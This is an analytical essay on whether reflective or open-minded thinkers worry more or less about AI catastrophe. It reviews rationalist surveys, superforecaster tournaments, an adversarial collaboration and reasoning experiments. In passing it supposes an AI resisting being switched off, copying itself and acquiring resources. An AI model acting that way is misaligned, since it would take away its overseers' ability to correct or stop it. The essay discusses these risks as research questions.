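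In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 20% are reflective, 20% are worried about AI, and the two traits are unrelated. On average, 400 people would be both, 1,600 only reflective, 1,600 only worried and 6,400 neither. The table shows the results of three assumptions about how likely each kind of person is to join.

| Chance of joining: neither / one / both | Reflective members who are worried | Other members who are worried | Correlation among members |
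|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 5% / 5% | 20% | 56% | -.36 |
| 1% / 5% / 25% | 56% | 56% | 0 |
| 1% / 2% / 25% | 76% | 33% | .42 |

In the top row, being either reflective or worried is enough reason to join, and being both adds nothing, which produces the negative correlation. In the middle row, reflection and worry each multiply the chance of joining by five, and the correlation stays at zero. In the bottom row, the community appeals mainly to people who are both reflective and worried, which produces a positive correlation although there was none before selection. So selection can shift the correlation in either direction, depending on how reflection and worry combine to affect the chance of joining.

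At least some rationalists seem to have joined for the reasoning. In both the 2012 and the 2024 surveys, about 22% of respondents had found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction in which Harry applies scientific thinking to magic. Other people presumably join because they are already worried about AI, and more of them may do so now that AI is in the news. This would make the top row more realistic than it was in 2012, but no survey has measured how reflection and worry combine to affect the chance of joining.

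Researchers could partly check for this distortion by asking members how they found the community and what they thought about AI at the time. Concern about AI probably had less influence on joining among people who came through the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, so the correlation between thinking style and concern should be less distorted in that group. It could still be distorted if those who found the AI discussions absurd soon left.

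### Influence after joining

People's views also change after they join these communities. New members make friends who worry about AI, read posts that take the danger for granted, and may find a job working on AI risk. Some become worried because they followed the argument closely and accept it, and others because people they respect are worried. Researchers can't easily tell the two groups apart from a survey taken afterwards.

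Membership could also raise scores on reasoning tests. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, readers who scored higher on a combined measure of involvement, which included reading the site, attending meetups and time in the community, gave less biased answers to four of the reasoning questions (r = .28). The association remained after the analyst accounted for intelligence. People who had read nearly all of the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, got 75% of these answers "right", compared with 57% of those who had never heard of them. The essays may have improved their reasoning, but readers may instead have learned to recognise this kind of question, or good reasoners may have been more likely to finish the essays.

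If involvement also correlates with concern about AI, it can make reasoning and concern rise together. Suppose the correlation between involvement and concern is .30. Involvement alone would then produce this correlation between reasoning scores and concern:

.28 × .30 = .08

Better reasoning and greater worry about AI might both come from spending years on the same website, so a correlation between them wouldn't necessarily mean that reasoning well makes people worry. Comparing people with equal involvement would remove this correlation, but it could also remove part of a real effect of thinking style, as could controlling for knowledge of AI.

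Social influence can also weaken a correlation by making members' views more alike. If everyone's opinion moved halfway towards a shared view, that alone would not change the correlation, because the order of opinions and their relative distances would stay the same. The random error in people's answers wouldn't shrink, though. Suppose that real differences and random error each account for half of the variance at first. After the move, real differences are half as wide and have a quarter of their former variance, so they account for only 20% of the new total:

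.125 / (.125 + .50) = .20

A correlation that was .12 would then fall to about .08:

.12 × √(.20 / .50) = .08

Not everyone conforms equally. Open-minded members might shift more toward the group's view because they listen to the arguments, or less because they also look for good objections. The effect on the correlation between open-mindedness and concern about AI risk would depend on their initial views and how much those views changed.

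To separate selection from influence, researchers would need to measure thinking style and concern about AI when people first encounter the community, then again a year or two later. Introductory courses on effective altruism would be a good place to recruit participants. Researchers would also need to follow those who drop out, because if sceptics leave, average concern among the remaining members will rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

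## Evidence from forecasters and AI specialists

Superforecasters earn that title by accurately predicting things like elections, wars and oil prices. They are a useful comparison group because they are careful thinkers who weren't selected for their views on AI, whereas some people may join effective altruism or LessWrong because they worry about it. Superforecasters have been much less worried about extinction than AI specialists have.

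There is decent evidence that superforecasters score high on measures of thinking style, but the worried specialists may well score high too. The specialists would have to score lower than the superforecasters for us to conclude that careful thinking reduces worry.

### What accurate forecasters have in common

From 2011 to 2013, an American intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament to find better ways of predicting world events. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests before they began.

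The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is:

(1 - 0.75)² + (0 - 0.25)² = 0.125

If the event doesn't happen, the score is 1.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions gives 0.50. The 743 forecasters averaged 0.30. Because people chose which questions to answer, the researchers compared each forecast with others on the same question. In the table below, a positive correlation means that people who scored higher on the measure tended to be more accurate.

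| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question | .49 |
| Working in a team | .30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | .30 |
| Fluid intelligence (visual pattern puzzles) | .23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | .18 and .20 |
| Training in probability | .17 |
| CRT | .15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .10 |

The CRT explains about 2% of the variance in accuracy and actively open-minded thinking explains 1%. These relationships are weak partly because the measures are unreliable. Correcting for the reliabilities that Mellers and colleagues report would raise the correlations to about .22 for the CRT and .13 for actively open-minded thinking. Range restriction is probably less of a problem for the CRT than the forecasters' high average suggests. They averaged 2.10, close to Frederick's MIT students, but their scores were about 90% as spread out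 as those in his whole sample. Range restriction is more of a problem for actively open-minded thinking, because the average was 5.91 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the lowest score was 4.

Open-mindedness had also predicted accuracy in the laboratory experiments by Haran and colleagues. In the tournament, it no longer significantly predicted accuracy once the researchers accounted for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, although it kept a small effect in a more detailed model. The analysis did not include need for cognition.

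The best predictor was how often people updated their forecasts, which sounds like open-mindedness in practice. But updating correlated at only .05 with scores on the open-mindedness scale, so people who strongly agreed that one should revise one's beliefs updated their forecasts barely more often than others did. The high scorers weren't necessarily insincere, since updating also takes time and interest. Still, the weak correlation suggests caution about using the scale to predict how people will respond to new information about AI.

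### How far superforecasters stand out

After the first year, the winning research team put its 60 best forecasters, roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams. These were the original superforecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared their second-year Brier scores with those of other participants, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

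| When people made the forecast | Working alone, no training | Ordinary team, with training | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Last week | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in its last week. Some of this advantage came from working together. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers (2015) gives four explanations for their success: cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation and a stimulating environment.

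The analysis of 743 forecasters left superforecasters out, but its correlations give a rough idea of how they should differ from the rest. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by each correlation gives the expected lead on each measure, in standard deviations:

Fluid intelligence: 2.42 × .23 = .56
CRT: 2.42 × .15 = .36
Actively open-minded thinking: 2.42 × .10 = .24

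A lead of .36 standard deviations on the CRT would mean an average score of about 2.45 out of 3, compared with 2.10 for the other forecasters. This is only an estimate, but it agrees with the wider research. Yagudin, Grilo and Leech (2023) report in *Good judgment* that fluid intelligence is strongly related to forecasting skill and that self-reported thinking styles are only weakly related to it.

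Yagudin and colleagues also describe a task that tests whether people ask for the right evidence. To judge whether a clue supports a theory, a person needs to know how likely the clue would be if the theory were true and how likely it would be if the theory were false. Most people forget to ask about the second. On a similar task, 41% of superforecasters chose a correct pair of facts, compared with 36% of ordinary forecasters and 32% of undergraduates.

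Superforecasters are probably much more reflective than the general public, then, but only somewhat more reflective than other people who enter forecasting tournaments.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for superforecasters and specialists from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and had incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive arguments. The table shows their median forecasts of the risks from AI by 2100.

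| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Specialists also gave higher probabilities for the other causes of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI. Months of discussion did little to narrow that gap.

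The forecasters and the AI specialists both gave estimates far below those of the public. The median American in the Rethink Priorities survey put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, compared with the specialists' 3%. Both groups were more used to small probabilities than most of the public, so the gap may reflect numeracy more than views about AI. It is therefore not clear evidence that reflective people are less worried.

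The gap between superforecasters and specialists is also weak evidence about cognitive reflection. Suppose that accuracy on short-run questions correlates at -.30 with concern about catastrophe. Since accuracy correlated at .15 with the CRT, accuracy alone would produce this correlation between the CRT and concern:

.15 × -.30 = -.045

Superforecasters differ from specialists in many other ways, including their jobs, their friends and how much they have read about AI. They have also had years of practice with questions for which the outside view, or judging from similar past cases, works well. The tournament's training taught this approach, and its questions stayed open for a few months on average. Forecasters who succeeded by assuming that dramatic change is rare have good reason to keep assuming it, whether or not it suits a question about 2100.

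Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists expected 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. This is evidence against superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI would improve, but it does not settle whether a very capable AI would try to harm people.

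### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't really absorbed the case for AI risk. Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had barely encountered it and had a dozen other questions to discuss. If he was right, reflective people might have become more worried once they had time to think the argument through.

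Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and other specialists whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, defined as either extinction or a collapse of civilisation or population lasting at least a million years.

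The sceptics read essays on the case for AI risk and questioned specialists. Members of the two groups debated online and held one-to-one video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The next table shows how their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed.

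| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The two groups converged slightly, partly in response to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

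The sceptics' and concerned participants' medians moved by similar amounts when measured in odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which multiplied the odds by 1.2, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, which divided them by 1.33. Percentage points are a poor way to compare changes at such different levels, so the concerned participants' fall of five points, against the sceptics' rise of 0.02, doesn't show that they were the more open-minded group.

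For example, if both groups learned something that was twice as likely if AI were going to cause a catastrophe as if it weren't, each person should double their odds. This would move a sceptic from 0.10% to 0.20% and a concerned participant from 25% to 40%. Both would have responded equally, but the gap between them would have grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups still disagreed. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists. Both said that sceptics doubt arguments with no real-world examples and that concerned people think alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend) is technically hard. People can list an argument without appreciating its strength, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood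 them. But participants had spent 80 hours on the question, so they were unlikely to be reporting only their first impressions.

### Where the two groups disagreed

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being in that time, and the concerned participants gave 40%.

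Timing accounted for much of the disagreement. Asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned participants gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave a median of 2450. A survey limited to extinction by 2100 would therefore class many people as unconcerned even though they expect AI to do terrible harm eventually.

The sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. But this explains only part of the gap, because the sceptics' median estimate for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years was still only 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned participants.

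Rosenberg and colleagues think the numbers reflected more general differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Sceptics also tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with several steps help with forecasting, and the concerned group was more willing to give them weight.

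This is the study's most relevant finding about thinking style because it is close to what argument-following means here. One sceptic complained of "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence". Another objected that extinction would require many steps, several of them improbable.

But some concerned participants believed that survival, rather than catastrophe, required a long chain of events. One wrote that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that humanity survives only if several things all happen. In the example at the start, five steps with an 80% chance each gave a 33% chance of catastrophe. If humanity instead needs all five steps to avoid catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 67%. Two people can both multiply the probabilities carefully and still reach different answers because they treat different outcomes as the default. None of the three measures of thinking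 style captures that difference.

The sceptics were willing to change their minds. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the concerned participants' median would fall from 25% to about 23%.

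Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, this one would do the most to narrow the disagreement between pairs of opponents, but it would close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair. Sceptics who want a demonstration before they accept a theory can still sincerely agree that people should revise their beliefs when they get new evidence.

Participants also said they would learn a lot from other people's opinions. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether respected people on its own side would change their estimates. This may be sensible, since a well-informed colleague usually has a reason for changing their mind. But two people with equal scores for open-mindedness could then reach very different estimates because they trust different colleagues.

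### Can high scorers be found on both sides?

If superforecasters tend to be reflective and open-minded, most of the 11 sceptics probably were too. The concerned participants probably were as well, though the evidence is less direct. Rosenberg and colleagues found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. As described earlier, effective altruists have scored higher than comparison groups on need for cognition and the CRT. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public track records on short-run forecasts.

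People with high scores therefore probably reached estimates as far apart as 0.12% and 20%. If so, a high score can't by itself determine whether someone worries about AI. This counts against the simplest versions of the two predictions described at the start, that people who think carefully about the argument all come to accept it or that they all come to see it as speculation.

The correlation could still be different from zero. Consider a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people with high CRT scores and 1,000 with low ones, in which 500 of the 2,000 are worried about an AI catastrophe.

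| High scorers who are worried | Low scorers who are worried | Correlation between score and worry |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | -.12 |
| 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 300 | 200 | .12 |

In all three cases, hundreds of high scorers are worried and hundreds are not, so researchers could easily find 11 thoughtful people on each side, whichever row was true. The adversarial collaboration shows that reflective people can disagree about AI, but it can't show how many are on each side, because Rosenberg and colleagues decided in advance to recruit equal numbers.

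The study also doesn't show that reflection increases disagreement, because it had no low scorers for comparison. It recruited people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap partly results from how the researchers chose participants.

### Giving both sides the same tests

A better test would compare the scores of sceptics and concerned specialists on the CRT, the need for cognition scale and the actively open-minded thinking scale. Eleven people on each side would be too few, because groups that small give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one and a quarter standard deviations. That is far larger than the estimated lead of superforecasters over other forecasters on the CRT. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 63 people in each group.

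The researcher would also need a longer, harder and less familiar test than the original CRT, because both groups might average around 2.5 out of 3 on the original. They would need a maths test as well.

A difference in scores between the groups could still come from their work, since full-time AI safety researchers and hobby forecasters also differ in education, age and social circles, any of which could affect their scores. A researcher could reduce this problem by testing within each group whether the more reflective members are more worried about AI. With 169 participants, a tournament would give an 80% chance of detecting an overall correlation of about .21, but the correlation within either group would have to be stronger to have the same chance of being detected.

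Superforecasters who came through the original tournament took the CRT and the actively open-minded thinking scale when they entered it, around a decade before the 2022 tournament, which included questions about extinction. Later debates about AI could not have affected those scores. Researchers could match them to later forecasts, although a comparison among superforecasters alone would suffer from range restriction.

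Newer panels offer a larger pool of participants. Todd, who joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025, says it compares forecasts of AI progress by experts, superforecasters and the public. If researchers added the three thinking measures and a question about catastrophe to a panel like that, they could compare people with different scores within each group, without choosing them for their views on AI.

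## Whether the scales measure willingness to follow an argument

Sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration produced similar lists of arguments about AI, but gave the same arguments very different weight. A scale could therefore measure how well people understand the case for AI risk and still miss what divides them. Argument-following, or letting one's belief move to where an explicit chain of reasoning leads, takes at least four things:

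- Understanding the steps. A person has to see, for example, why an AI might resist being switched off even though nobody designed it to.
- Judging validity, which means asking whether the conclusion follows from the steps, however hard it is to believe.
- Combining uncertain steps. Five steps that each seem likely can still lead to an unlikely conclusion.
- Trusting the result against the outside view. Someone whose steps multiply to 33% may adopt that number, or may decide that predictions of doom have such a poor record that the number means little.

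The three measures cover these parts unevenly.

| Part | CRT | Need for cognition | Actively open-minded thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the steps | Partly, through intelligence | Partly, through effort | Little evidence |
| Judging validity | Yes | Weakly | To some extent |
| Combining uncertain steps | Probably, through numeracy | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Trusting the result | No | No | No |

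Understanding the argument probably matters most among the public. High CRT scorers tend to be good at solving unfamiliar problems, so they should find a complicated argument easier to follow, and people who enjoy thinking should be more willing to try to follow it. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the subject at length and still put the risk at about 0.1%.

### Strong and weak arguments

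If people with a high need for cognition follow arguments more closely, a strong argument should persuade them more than it persuades other people, and a weak one should persuade them less. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the argument's strength depends on the reader's need for cognition. The table shows invented averages for agreement with a proposal, on a scale from 1 to 9.

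| Readers | Strong argument | Weak argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Low need for cognition | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The interaction is the gap between the two differences, 4 - 2 = 2. Both groups average 5, so need for cognition has no correlation with agreement even though it affects how people respond to arguments. Gullible readers would instead agree more with both arguments, and the interaction would be zero.

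A survey about AI can't detect this interaction between willingness to follow an argument and the argument's strength, because it doesn't vary the strength. It covers only one level of strength, and people disagree about which. People who follow arguments closely should be more worried than others if the case for AI catastrophe is strong, and less worried if it is weak. Either a positive or a negative correlation between scale scores and worry could therefore come from following arguments closely, and we can't tell from the survey alone whether it does.

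In a classic experiment, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) chose students from the top and bottom thirds on need for cognition and had them read either strong or weak arguments for making undergraduates at their university take comprehensive exams. Both groups found the strong arguments more compelling, but the difference was larger among those high in need for cognition. This interaction explained 17% of the variance that the experiment's other effects did not explain.

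Later experiments found a much smaller interaction or none. Charles Ebersole and a large team tried to reproduce the result with 2,365 students at 20 sites, and the interaction explained less than 0.01% of the variance. However, their strong arguments were only slightly more compelling than their weak ones, and their six-statement need for cognition scale had an internal consistency of only .67. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then revised the procedure and found the interaction.

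In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tested the revised procedure with 1,219 people across nine locations. They found the interaction too, but it explained only about 2.4% of the variance (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6% to 5.3%). Cacioppo and colleagues had left out the middle third of students, which makes an effect look larger, but that could explain only a small part of the drop from 17%.

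An interaction of 2.4% is what we would see if need for cognition correlated at about .16 with agreement among people who read the strong arguments and at about -.16 among those who read the weak ones:

√.024 = .16

People who enjoy thinking seem to respond slightly more to the quality of an argument. This is the best experimental evidence that any of the three scales measures part of a person's willingness to follow an argument. It also suggests that need for cognition would correlate only weakly with concern about AI even if everyone had just read the same clearly strong argument. University exams are an easier subject than AI risk, because students may dislike the idea of another exam but don't find it absurd.

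### Giving people time to think

An experiment on moral judgment comes closer to the case of AI catastrophe in one respect, because it tested arguments for a conclusion that repels most people. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) described consensual incest between adult siblings and gave people either a strong or a weak argument defending it. The strong argument was more persuasive only when people had extra time to think before judging.

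If this result held up, it would suggest that reflection helps people accept a conclusion they reject at first, provided the argument for it is good. It would not show that people with high CRT scores do this more than others, because the experiment varied how long people had to think rather than comparing more and less reflective people.

The result has not held up well. A later paper with the same main title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), reports two replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to think about the argument. In the first, with 347 students, neither the argument's strength nor the time made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument did slightly better, but extra time did not increase its advantage.

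Paxton and colleagues also reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after taking the CRT, supposedly because the test put them in a reflective mood. This finding is doubtful too, because an online atlas of replications lists two failed attempts to repeat the study (FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*). In at least one, people who took the CRT first did not give more utilitarian answers.

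### Valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions

A more precise test of whether people can judge an argument separately from its conclusion uses syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Psychologists ask people whether the conclusion follows from the premises. People tend to accept conclusions they already believe and reject ones they don't, which is called belief bias. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives the results of the best-known experiment, which Jonathan Evans and two colleagues published in 1983. The table paraphrases its examples.

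| Syllogism | Valid? | Believable conclusion? | People who called it valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | Yes | Yes | 92% |
| No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | Yes | No | 46% |
| No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No | Yes | 92% |
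| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | No | No | 8% |

The valid argument that some cigarettes are not addictive is the one most similar to the case for AI catastrophe. Its premises are that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. The conclusion follows from these, but more than half of the participants said it didn't.

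High CRT scorers do better on such problems. Thomson and Oppenheimer found a correlation of .56 with the original CRT, which is among the strongest between any of the three measures and a part of argument-following. But ability probably accounts for much of this correlation. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* cites research showing that people with a larger working memory, which holds information in mind briefly, also do better at syllogisms.

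Some belief-bias tests also give a perfect score to a person who rejects every argument. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* used eight syllogisms with believable conclusions that did not follow, like the one about roses described earlier, so the right answer to all eight was no. A test of willingness to follow an argument also needs valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, which that person would get wrong.

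Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants to separate two things: how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, and how readily they call any argument valid. They found that an unbelievable conclusion generally makes people less willing to call an argument valid, but no better or worse at judging which arguments are valid. The effect of belief also seemed to vary with people's reasoning ability. If the same holds for AI, someone who finds extinction absurd may reason about it as well as anyone else but need more convincing before accepting the argument.

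CRT scores may be related to that demand as well as to skill. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that people with higher CRT scores were less inclined to believe political statements, whether true or false. Such general scepticism could produce a negative correlation between CRT scores and concern about AI even if nobody had examined the argument.

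People can also judge an argument valid without believing its conclusion. A perfect reasoner would call the second syllogism in the table valid and still think that all cigarettes are addictive, because the premise that nothing addictive is cheap is false. Similarly, someone could agree that AI catastrophe would follow from the five steps but reject one of them. People taking syllogism tests have to take the premises as given, so the tests leave out whether the premises are true, which is what people mostly disagree about in the case of AI.

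### Bad arguments in everyday language

Arguments about AI don't come as syllogisms, so a study of ordinary arguments is more relevant. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* asked 1,325 Finns to rate how well justified arguments were, from 1 to 5. Fifty of the arguments were fallacies about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One opposed nuclear power on the grounds that splitting atoms is unnatural.

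The next table shows how the three measures were related to people's ratings of the fallacies. A negative number means that people who scored higher found the fallacies less convincing. The last three columns give regression coefficients, which are on a similar scale to correlations but are adjusted for the other thinking measures.

| Measure | Correlation, all fallacies | Coefficient, all fallacies | Coefficient, fallacies for one's own side | Coefficient, fallacies for the other side |
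|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | -.38 | -.22 | -.18 | -.17 |
| CRT (mostly CRT-2 problems) | -.29 | -.10 | -.13 | .04 |
| Need for cognition | -.24 | -.05 | About 0 | -.10 |

Actively open-minded thinking was the best predictor of spotting fallacies, even though the scale was not very reliable. It predicted equally well whether the fallacies supported or opposed people's opinions. People with high CRT scores were better at spotting fallacies that supported their own opinions, which is the harder task. People with a high need for cognition were better only at spotting fallacies that opposed their opinions. If that pattern extends to AI, a high need for cognition would make people who find extinction absurd better at finding flaws in the argument for it, but would not make worried people more critical of that argument.

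The result for actively open-minded thinking may also explain a puzzle. Studies have found little or no correlation between this trait and myside bias, the tendency to judge arguments for one's own side more kindly. Researchers usually measure the bias as a difference between two ratings. In the Finnish study, fallacies for one's own side averaged 2.63 and those for the other side 1.98, a difference of 0.65. If open-minded people rate both kinds 0.2 points lower, the difference stays the same:

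2.43 - 1.78 = 0.65

Open-minded people would then be harder to fool without being any more even-handed.

Like the test with eight invalid syllogisms, the study measured only how people respond to bad arguments. It included 20 strong arguments as filler but left them out of the analysis, so a person who gave every argument the lowest rating would have looked like an excellent judge. Following an argument also requires accepting good ones, and the results show only that high scorers resist bad ones.

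Opinions also mattered more than thinking style. Across the ten sets of fallacies, people's attitudes to the topic explained 21% of the variance in ratings on average, while thinking styles and scientific literacy added about 7%. An American experiment that included good arguments found a similar imbalance. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, had 112 people rate short political arguments from 1 to 6. Some were good and others contradicted themselves. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher. But each extra point of prior belief in the conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 7, added 0.20, so going from complete disbelief to complete belief made almost twice as much difference as the argument's quality:

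6 × 0.20 = 1.2

Deans-Browne and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily irrational. If someone has good reason to think a conclusion is false, an argument for it probably contains a mistake, and it makes sense to rate the argument lower even before finding the mistake. Most people treat a clever proof that 1 equals 2 this way. Whether they should treat the case for AI catastrophe the same way depends on how good their reasons are for thinking its conclusion is false.

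### Multiplying the steps

Someone who accepts every step of an argument as likely still has to combine the steps into a single probability. If there are five steps at 80% each, a person who goes by general impression will say about 80%, while one who multiplies will say 33%. People who are good with numbers, as high CRT scorers tend to be, should be less likely to make the mistake of not multiplying. Multiplying would usually lower their estimates, so numerical skill could produce a negative correlation between CRT scores and stated probability without any difference in how people think about AI.

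Multiplying can also give the wrong answer unless each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If a person gives each of five steps 80% without that assumption, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how the steps are related. For example, if companies lose control of one kind of AI system, they may be more likely to lose control of another, which would make the chance of both higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

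The total also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Splitting one step into two and giving each 80% lowers the total from 33% to 26%, although the argument hasn't changed. A careful person should notice that each half of a split step ought to be more likely than the whole step.

The Finnish study suggests that many people find such chains hard to judge. Participants found two of its five types of fallacy especially convincing: the slippery slope, which says that a small step will lead to disaster, and the appeal to ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. As the researchers note, whether a slippery slope is a bad argument depends on how likely the consequence is. A sceptic might call the case for AI catastrophe a slippery slope, but that wouldn't settle whether the case is sound, because people disagree about how likely the catastrophe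 is.

### How much to trust the result

The last part of argument-following is deciding how far to trust the answer. A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let c, a number from 0 to 1, stand for a person's trust in the argument. Then:

belief = c × (product of the steps) + (1 - c) × (outside-view rate)

Imagine two people who are equally good at reasoning. Both understand the five steps, give each of them 80% and multiply correctly to get 33%. Both also take the outside view that disasters of this kind have a 0.1% chance of happening this century. The first person trusts the argument a good deal (c = 0.6) and the second hardly at all (c = 0.01):

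0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.20
0.01 × 0.33 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.004

The first person's estimate is 20% and the second's is about 0.4%, a nearly fiftyfold difference. Disagreement about the steps can matter much less, as the next table shows.

| Trust in the argument (c) | Estimate if each step is 80% | Estimate if each step is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

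The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has fitted it to data, and few people have a definite outside-view rate in mind. People also disagree about what to compare AI with, and therefore about the right rate.

Still, the example shows why a stated probability is weak evidence of someone's willingness to follow an argument. Of two people who say 3%, one may assign each of the five steps a probability of 80% but give the argument little trust (c = 0.1), while the other trusts the argument completely but assigns each step only 50%. If both became convinced that one step was certain, the first person's estimate would barely change and the second's would double.

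### Whether to distrust persuasive arguments

Scott Alexander makes the case for a low c in his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He describes reading unorthodox theories of ancient history and finding them convincing, then finding the rebuttals convincing too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless in this field, and that he did better to ignore the arguments and stick with what most experts believed.

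The reasoning can be put in terms of probability. Suppose a person starts with a belief of 0.1% in some claim and then meets an argument for it that they can't fault. If they find 90% of arguments for true claims convincing, but also 60% of arguments for false ones, being convinced multiplies the odds by only 1.5:

0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5

Their belief should rise from 0.1% to 0.15%. If they find only 1% of arguments for false claims convincing, the odds should rise ninetyfold and the belief to about 8%. So how much a person should trust an argument depends on how well they can tell good arguments from bad ones in that field.

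Ebersole and colleagues found a small interaction between need for cognition and argument strength, which suggests that people with a high need for cognition are only slightly better than others at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Enjoying thought therefore gives them little reason to trust a convincing argument more than other people do.

Selection is also a problem, because most people hear the arguments that others chose to repeat, and those may have been repeated because they are persuasive rather than because they are right. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that population was growing faster than the food supply and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. His argument was easy to follow and many educated people accepted it, but famine on that scale didn't come.

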